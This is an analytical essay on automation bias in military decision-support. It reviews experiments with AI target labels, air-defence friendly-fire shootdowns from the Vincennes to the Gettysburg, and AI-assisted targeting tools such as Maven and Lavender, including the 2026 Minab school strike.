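In an Australian Army-funded simulation, the advice appeared while participants were deciding. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, holding either a weapon or something harmless such as a phone. The participant could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

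Some clips had on-screen labels like those that image-recognition software produces. The labels were right in some of these clips and wrong in others. Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suspected that their first 54 participants could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still had no significant effect. But a larger share of participants felt that the labels affected them. When a label was wrong, 45.2% said it had influenced their decision negatively, up from 34.2% with clear footage.

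One of the harmless objects was a camera with an unusual shape. When the footage was clear, the label was wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the stranger held a rifle and 32% if the stranger held the camera. Although participants could have used the help, correct labels did not detectably improve their decisions in that set of clips.

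Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes. They add that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study was too small to show that labels have no effect. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Wrong labels are unlikely to help people, so the difference is probably noise, but the study could have missed a real effect of the same size.

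#### Reversing a correct judgement

The most worrying results come from simulated drone-strike experiments that Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024. People often reversed correct judgements after a machine disagreed with them at random. The random disagreement contained no information about the target, so following it could only turn a correct judgement into a wrong one.

These results show that a simulated decision about killing does not by itself make people resist a machine, but they don't measure how often people would defer to a system that is usually right. Someone who doesn't know that a machine is guessing may reasonably reconsider when it disagrees, especially if they were unsure at first, but it is a mistake to give the machine more weight than its performance justifies.

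### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the rates are calculated. Suppose participants complete 100 trials with AI advice, and the advice is wrong in 50 of them. In 40 of those 50, their first answer is right, but in 10 of the 40 they switch to the AI's wrong answer. A study could report that they followed wrong advice in 10% of all trials, in 20% of trials with wrong advice, or in 25% of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct answer. The behaviour is the same, but the last figure sounds far more alarming than the first. The 3.9% for cadets is a share of all trials, while a rate of reversals after disagreement is closer to the last figure.

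The experiments also presented the advice at different points and measured different things.

| Experiment | When the advice appears | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Kahn | After a first answer | Any change of answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | After a first answer | Changes to a wrong answer, and failures to change to a right one |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Before the decision | Difference in approval between human and AI sources |
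| Dobos and colleagues | During the decision | Correct decisions with right, wrong and no labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | After a first judgement | Reversals when the machine disagrees |

The timing of the advice probably matters. A participant who has already called an aircraft friendly has an answer to defend and can notice that the AI disagrees. In the airfield case, the soldiers see the software's hostile mark before they have formed a view, and it may influence what they look for. If so, experiments that ask for a first answer will understate automation bias in real systems. But judging first is not enough to protect people, because participants in Holbrook's experiments did so and still changed their minds. None of these studies tested the effect of timing directly by giving one group the advice before judging and another group the same advice afterwards.

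High stakes might make people more cautious about machines. The Israeli results support this, since the gap was larger when more civilians were at risk, but Holbrook's participants were also making simulated life-and-death decisions. The options available may explain the difference. A person who doubts a recommended strike can decline to approve it, which feels safe, but when someone has to call an aircraft friendly or hostile, either answer could get people killed. Doubt about the machine then doesn't favor either answer, and doubt about one's own eyesight may matter more.

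Self-confidence seems to affect reliance. In the nine-country survey, people who had done well in practice changed their answers less often, and the Australian trainees remained very confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. Differences in self-confidence could explain why some people ignore a machine while others defer to it, but they can't explain all of the results without a common measure of how sure participants were.

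Time pressure plausibly makes people rely more on AI advice, but this has been poorly tested. Participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with a more obscured aircraft, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from time pressure. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, slightly longer than the soldiers at the airfield have.

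Dobos and colleagues warned participants about the machine's errors, while Horowitz and Kahn told some of theirs that it had been extensively tested. The description of testing mattered most to people who already had above-average trust in AI and made little difference to those with less. The effect of a machine's reputation therefore depends on a person's general attitude to AI, so the same interface could produce over-reliance in one unit and neglect in another.

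My arithmetic example and these differences in design remove much of the apparent contradiction.

A real difference remains between Holbrook's participants, who often gave up correct judgements, and the West Point cadets, who seldom did. Training, skill at the task and the way the machine presented itself could each explain it, and only an experiment that varied them separately could show which does.

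### What the experiments leave out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither could reproduce a tired crew at the end of a night shift or the weeks of routine over which checking declines. In the aircraft surveys, the advice was right about half the time and participants got no feedback on it after the practice rounds, so they had little chance to build up the kind of trust that worried Bainbridge. A cadet who resists bad advice from an unfamiliar algorithm might accept it after months of using the software. Long experience could also make a crew less trusting, if they had seen the software make a serious mistake.

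The aircraft surveys also tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. They could not test whether participants would miss a threat because the machine had failed to flag it. Kahn and colleagues note this limit, which arose because participants had no second chance to answer in rounds without advice. At the airfield, the untested error would be missing a hostile drone that the software marks as friendly or never displays.

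Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI can also influence a decision before anyone sees a recommendation, by determining which options reach a commander. In his example, the software highlights one building on a screen full of them while the aircraft overhead are running out of fuel. A commander might examine that building carefully, reject it for good reasons, and still never consider the others. In an experiment that presents one target and records a yes or no, this would count as independent judgement.

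Finally, survey participants answer for themselves, while soldiers work under orders. If a headquarters demands more targets per day, or its procedures require staff to accept the software's output unless they can prove it wrong, an officer whose trust in the software is well calibrated may still approve recommendations despite doubting them. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault would then lie with the organisation, not the officer's bias. They suggest studying this problem in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

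## How air-defence crews misread automated systems

The experiments lasted minutes and put nobody in danger, whereas air-defence accidents involve trained crews at real consoles with live missiles. Investigators can often compare recorded radar data with what people remember. But they study crews that fired at the wrong aircraft, and hardly ever crews that doubted a warning and held fire, so their findings can show how a team fails but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

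Shootdowns with similar outcomes can have different causes, so it helps to ask of each one what the system sensed, what it displayed, what the crew inferred, and what could have corrected them. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews believed false warnings from their system, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate radar data in 1988.

### The British Tornado, March 2003

The US Army first fielded Patriot, a ground-based system, against aircraft and later adapted it to shoot down ballistic missiles. In the 2003 war it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

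On the night of 22 March, a Patriot radar tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's computer classified tracks partly by flight profile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world, were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

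The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had only about a minute to decide, though that is longer than the ten-second veto Cummings attributes to Patriot crews. They concluded they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

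Several separate failures led to that decision.

The computer classified the track by the criteria its programmers had given it, so this was not a malfunction. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, adds that battalion headquarters could have passed narrower criteria to the battery by voice for the crew to type in.

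Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before engine start, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the airmen had no reason to use them.

The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy argues that the codes would have provided a double-check. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have responded to a Mode 1 query either.

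The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile. A soldier who saw the missile symbol and then learned that the track had not answered might have taken these as two separate reasons to fire.

**Training.** The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the specific ones in Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a later study of the crews' performance. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that Patriot had misclassified tracks in earlier operational tests, but information about the problem never reached the training courses. Crews went on believing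 that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills.

The crew trusted the software because the Army had taught them to. The shootdown came early in the war, before they could have spent months watching the software get things right in Iraq, so this case differs from the gradual loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described.

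**Links to other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The British board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. McCarthy doubts that anyone could have identified it over the relay in time. He thinks the earlier decision to let a battery operate with a single means of identification mattered more.

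Other batteries were isolated too. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis warships lacked the links and common design needed to combine their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented it, but so would narrower criteria, and probably a data link or a few seconds' delay. IFF failure was the most foreseeable of these problems. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. When an army knows from such exercises that its IFF is unreliable, it shouldn't let a battery depend on it alone.

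### The US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that the arrangement failed within two weeks.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found one of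 the F/A-18s instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

This is a clear example of mode confusion, the belief that a system is in one operating state when it is in another. Putting the launchers on standby had changed control by exception into something close to control by consent, but the order that now gave consent sounded like a precaution. The director either did not know that the order gave consent or forgot it under pressure.

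The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command's summary gave a different account. In that account, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and decided it was being targeted. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

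The accounts disagree about whether the radar was tracking the jet or a phantom, and about whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley's 2007 report describes the jet as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. His later account explains more, but it is a personal recollection written many years after the event. The summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile. The dispute over the order may be smaller than it looks, since Hawley calls the instruction to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", and investigators may have described that instruction as an order to engage.

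The agreement between the batteries deserved less weight than it received. Two reports are much stronger evidence than one if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the same interference may have affected both. A track from a different kind of sensor, or a list of aircraft due back through the area, would have been a better check.

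The Army's board of inquiry thought the director could still have stopped the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

Stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars had already caused Patriot batteries to report false targets during the 1991 Gulf War, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units that had begun the air war in automatic mode switched to manual so that operators could decide when to fire, but by 2003 the Army was using automatic mode again.

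Misidentification also happened in the other direction in 2003, when an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Nobody was hurt.

### Rare missiles among thousands of friendly flights

Two of the eleven targets that US Patriot units fired at during the campaign were allied aircraft, and the other nine were ballistic missiles. Hawley's 2007 report calculates that 18% of these engagements were friendly fire. The risk per flight was much lower, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500.

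The large gap between them comes from the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among everything observed. The Defense Science Board counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, so friendly sorties outnumbered them by more than 4,500 to one. At that ratio, even very accurate software produces many false warnings. Suppose it flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags either 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 or 1 in 2,000. These rates are invented, since the actual ones are not public.

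| | False alarm on 1 sortie in 10,000 | False alarm on 1 sortie in 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles flagged (99% of 9) | 8.91 | 8.91 |
| Friendly sorties flagged (of 41,000) | 4.10 | 20.50 |
| All flags | 13.01 | 29.41 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68.5% | 30.3% |

Friendly aircraft trigger almost a third of the better software's missile warnings and more than two-thirds of the worse software's. Detecting every missile would raise the better software's share of correct warnings only from 68.5% to 68.7%. For 95% of warnings to be correct, the software could make a false alarm on no more than about 1 sortie in 87,000.

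The result depends on what one counts. Iraq launched more than nine missiles; Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information found 23 launches documented in an Army report, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). If all 23 had come within the system's view, the shares of correct flags would rise to about 85% and 53%. Counting by sortie, however, makes the software look better by understating how many chances it had to err. There were more than 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million observations (another invented figure), an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms.

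The average also hides a difference between types of warning. None of the eleven US engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile, and the only "anti-radiation missile" that US units shot down was the Tornado. The anti-radiation missile symbol on that crew's screen therefore deserved much less trust than a ballistic missile symbol. The crew could not have known the final count early in the war, but their commanders could have told them which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was thought to have.

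The base rate also changes from hour to hour. A missile warning that follows a reported launch in Iraq is much more likely to be right than one that appears while friendly aircraft are returning to base. A crew can take this into account only if somebody tells them about the launch or the aircraft, which is another reason the missing data link mattered.

A crew may be right to fire even when a warning is more likely to be wrong than right. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and failing to stop one could have killed far more people than were in any Tornado. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed intercepts, a ninth that was probable, and no damage or deaths from those missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims all nine without qualification. The base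 rate is a good reason to make a quick, independent check when there is time, but it hardly justifies ignoring the system.

Hawley's 2017 account shows the risk of the opposite reaction. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, though there were no more missiles to stop after the order.

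### The *Vincennes*, July 1988

The cruiser *Vincennes* used Aegis, a network of radars, computers and displays that can track many targets at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the *Vincennes* destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

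Aegis measured the aircraft's range and altitude accurately. The ship also received a Mode III IFF reply, which could have come from an airliner or a military aircraft. Then an operator detected a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the identification.

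The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a likely explanation from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who endorsed the findings. The operator had set his equipment's range gate to receive replies from a particular distance, around the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so he had to keep moving it by hand. If he left it over the airfield, he could have picked up a reply from another aircraft there and attributed it to the airliner, even with the equipment working as designed. Atmospheric conditions that day made this more likely because they were bending radio signals over unusual distances.

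The altitude error came later. The captain, Will Rogers, received the correct range and altitude until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when the officer relaying tactical information began to report that it was descending. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order to fire. He made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

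The investigators could not explain how the officer reached this conclusion. Three other members of the watch supported him, but they may not have reached the same conclusion independently. The display did not show the trend in altitude, so Crowe recommended adding the word "ascending" or "descending". He also wanted a senior officer to confirm such reports when the captain was close to firing.

Crowe wrote in his endorsement that the Aegis sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to judge that themselves, and the ship's first label for the airliner was "unidentified assumed hostile". They misread measurements that should have made them doubt that they were under attack. Some later accounts wrongly claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which would mean that the crew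 overruled a correct machine, a case of algorithm aversion.

Accounts differ on how much the misreading mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that mistaken readings of speed and altitude led Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone was decisive. Rogers had less than five minutes from learning of the possible threat, and the aircraft was heading straight for him and did not answer repeated warnings. Intelligence had also warned of a possible attack that weekend. Crowe argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label.

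Crowe was defending the officers involved and had given the public an inaccurate account, so his opinion isn't conclusive. But if he was right, a better altitude display would probably not have saved the airliner. The ship's crew would have needed positive evidence that it was civilian, such as an answer to their radio calls or a timely reminder that a scheduled flight was running 27 minutes late.

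### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, fired two missiles, shot down an American F/A-18F and almost shot down another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Navy's findings, released in December 2025, describe a fault in IFF, a change of watch, a captain with low situation awareness and a crew that failed to correct him.

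As in the airfield case, a friendly aircraft may fail to send an IFF reply because its transponder is broken, but the ship's own equipment may also be at fault. A crew that knows IFF is unreliable can allow for this, but to one that doesn't, a friendly jet can look like an incoming missile or one of the attack drones that ships in the Red Sea had been facing for months.

A change of watch makes it easier for a crew to lose track of what has been happening. The people leaving may know which jets are due back and which equipment has been giving trouble, but their replacements have to learn this from a short handover and the displays. Those displays may mean less to someone who hasn't watched the last hour of traffic. The plant operators Bainbridge described used to come in early for this reason, but a crew in combat can't always do so.

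The captain of the *Gettysburg* had a poor picture of events, and his crew neither corrected it nor stopped his mistake. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, mistaken reports had come up to the captain from his crew. The trained people in a combat centre act as safeguards only if they judge for themselves and speak up.

Suppose each of three people has a 70% chance of spotting an error. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 97.3%. If two of them adopt the third's view, the chance is still 70%. If all three see the error but none is willing to contradict the captain, their skill makes no difference to what the ship does.

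The *Gettysburg* findings are better evidence of lost situation awareness than of automation bias. In the Tornado case, software chose the wrong target and people deferred to it, but the *Gettysburg* findings are not mainly about that kind of error. The Army and Navy also run their automated defences differently, so comparisons with Patriot need care.

### Kuwait, March 2026, and early blame

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. According to later reports, a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down. Early commentary had blamed automated air defences, which was easy to believe because of Patriot's history.

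A fighter pilot may depend on IFF and on directions from controllers, so faulty information could still have contributed to the loss of the F-15Es. But a pilot who picks out an aircraft and fires at it has a different role from a crew supervising a launcher in automatic mode. Unless investigators establish who fired and what information they had, the losses should not count as a failure of automated air defence.

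The first explanation of the *Vincennes* case was also wrong. Crowe initially told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found it had been climbing at a lower speed, inside the corridor. Meanwhile, suspicion had fallen on Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame moved to the sailors when parts of Fogarty's report leaked. Neither explanation was complete, because the sailors misread accurate data, but the displays made the altitude trend hard to see.

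Investigations can be slow to improve on a first account. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 shootdown, and still did not explain why the operators saw a missile. To tell a machine's error from a crew's, investigators need the recorded tracks, the IFF queries and replies, the operating mode of each launcher, and the exact words of the orders. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown depends on the launchers' operating mode and the wording of the orders, which investigators could not have learned from the wreckage.

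## Target recommendations and the time left to check them

Air-defence crews may have seconds to judge a radar track. Staff who plan strikes on fixed sites, such as naval bases, can take months, but they still run short of time if their commanders want a thousand targets at once. Extra time only helps reviewers who can check a recommendation against evidence other than the data behind it.

### From a database to a strike

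Preparation for a strike on a fixed site usually starts years before a war, when an intelligence analyst enters a building in a database and labels it, for example as part of a naval base. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the main database. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which covers Iran, have built up a list of possible targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

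After a commander sets the objectives for an operation, staff choose targets to meet them. They now do much of this work in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can also rank possible targets and propose a unit and a weapon for each. Lawyers and commanders then review the targets, and launch crews carry out the strikes.

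Palantir's system has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, since late 2024. Accounts differ on how much the model does. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance, while Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

Moving targets go through a shorter process, because software may have to find them in fresh imagery. Maven began in 2017 as a project to do this with drone footage. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures may be out of date, and they measure how well the software recognises objects, not how well it would notice that a database entry is ten years old.

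For fixed sites, an old entry in the target file is often the greater danger. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that a lawyer who relies on the DIA's label can't discover that it is wrong. Nor can anyone else who reads only the target file, however carefully.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of errors on a target list that come from the shared database, and suppose that reviewers who read only the file never catch these. Let *c* be the chance that a reviewer catches any other error, and let *n* be the number of reviewers, working independently. Then

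Share of errors that pass = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ

In an invented example, half of the errors come from the database, and each reviewer misses those but catches 70% of the rest. One reviewer lets 65% of all errors through, three let 51% through, and a hundred could not get that share below 50%. A single reviewer with a recent satellite image might catch more errors than all of them.

Albergotti reports that in US practice, people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images from different dates. But a reviewer with an old image and an old label has little reason to think anything is odd.

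### How long a review takes

If software recommends 1,000 targets and a proper review of each takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 333 hours in total, or about 17 hours for each of 20 reviewers. These figures are illustrative, since some sites take longer to check and others are obvious.

| Hours each of 20 reviewers works | Time for each of 1,000 recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 20 minutes |
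| 8 | 9.6 minutes |
| 1 | 72 seconds |

The last row is close to a goal of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, described the corps's work with Maven. In its exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, and the corps hoped to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. Some of those decisions would be to reject a target, which may take only a moment. But 72 seconds is not long enough to get a new satellite image and compare it with an old one.

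The war against Iran in 2026 shows what the pace looked like in combat. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At 20 minutes each, that daily average would take 114 hours to review, a little under six hours for each of 20 reviewers. A modest staff could manage this, so the average pace of the campaign didn't by itself rule out careful checking. (Staff must also review targets that they end up rejecting, which would add to the total.)

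Planners could have checked most fixed sites well before the war, so even the first day's targets need not have been rushed. But the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare proposed target lists, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Planners could have spent the saved hours checking the underlying intelligence, but whether they do so depends on what their commanders ask for.

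#### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Faster planning does not necessarily produce worse plans. The US Air Force has been testing this since 2025 in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Crews work through simulated battle problems with and without software. According to the Air Force's own figures, software in the second experiment produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered about 30 times as many options as people working alone. A general involved in the programme said afterwards that not all of those options were viable.

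The third experiment gave much better results. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people working without it, who took about 19 minutes. This is impressive, but it compares the best of several products with people in general, and the Air Force, which wants the software, did the measuring.

The test also covers only part of the problem, because a plan can be tactically valid, with the right aircraft and enough fuel, and still send a missile to a building that someone mislabelled. Talbert still thinks the Air Force's targeting trials are a model worth copying, because he thinks the tools help people concentrate on the judgements that matter. That is plausible when the software leaves people time to make those judgements.

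### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about rushed reviews concern two systems that Israel has used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They reportedly did this even though the army knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

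One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, rather than the 333 hours in the example above. If 10% of the names were wrong, 100 of the 1,000 people would not be militants. Checking that each target was male would catch only the women among those 100.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested, and outsiders can't inspect the records that might settle the dispute.

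Even if the officers' account is accurate, their superiors' orders may explain what they describe better than automation bias does, and later reporting gives more weight to the orders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. An officer who trusted Lavender exactly as much as its reliability warranted could still have approved a great many strikes under that limit.

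Commanders also choose how strong the evidence must be before the software marks someone. Lowering that threshold produces more names and more mistakes, even if reviewers trust the software no more than before. The replica-system experiment with Israeli military personnel found no automation bias, which fits an explanation based on thresholds. But very short reviews would still matter, because they remove the chance to catch the additional mistakes.

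### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to the base. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account of what went wrong is the one in the Los Angeles Times, which comes from unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. (Just Security's earlier analysis counted three missiles.)

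Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) gives a full range of 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured. Official Iranian figures fell from at least 175 dead, an early count cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), to 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, of whom 120 were pupils. Some reports give 168 as the number of children alone, which the prosecutor's count contradicts.

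#### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website or other online presence for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

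At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

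Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. If Kaine (2026) is right, several reviews failed to remove the error, as the formula above would predict if each reviewer worked from the old record.

According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets as badly out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's summary places the alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Old data was not unusual, since target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Staff who see the same alert on many targets may come to treat it as routine, though nobody has reported that this happened here.

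The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on that team reviewed the site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

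#### Did AI play a part?

Most early accounts did not blame new technology for the error. In March, officials told the New York Times that it was unlikely to have been the cause. Albergotti's sources went further, arguing that AI would probably have avoided the error, because software could have compared the images or found the school with an internet search. The mistaken label did come from people, and it predated Maven.

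To explain why nobody caught the mistake, officials in the inquiry later said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It isn't clear why they expected this. If they did, the lack of a warning misled them, which is a form of automation bias. About six weeks before the war, Talbert had warned that "The AI already checked that" was among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

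Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both claims can be true even if staff relied on Maven too much, because users can expect more of a system than its maker promised. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. The check was therefore feasible, which supports Albergotti's sources and Palantir's critics equally.

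The two leaked accounts are hard to reconcile. If commanders saw alerts about old data and bypassed them, they were ignoring a machine rather than deferring to one. Perhaps the commanders saw the alerts while other staff, working in Maven, saw none and assumed the data was sound. Only the inquiry's records could show what each group saw.

The evidence so far indicates that people created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and that reliance on Maven may have been one reason the error persisted. It does not show that an AI system chose the school by mistake, or that the school would have been safe without Maven, since the list people used would have had the same label.

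#### The inquiry

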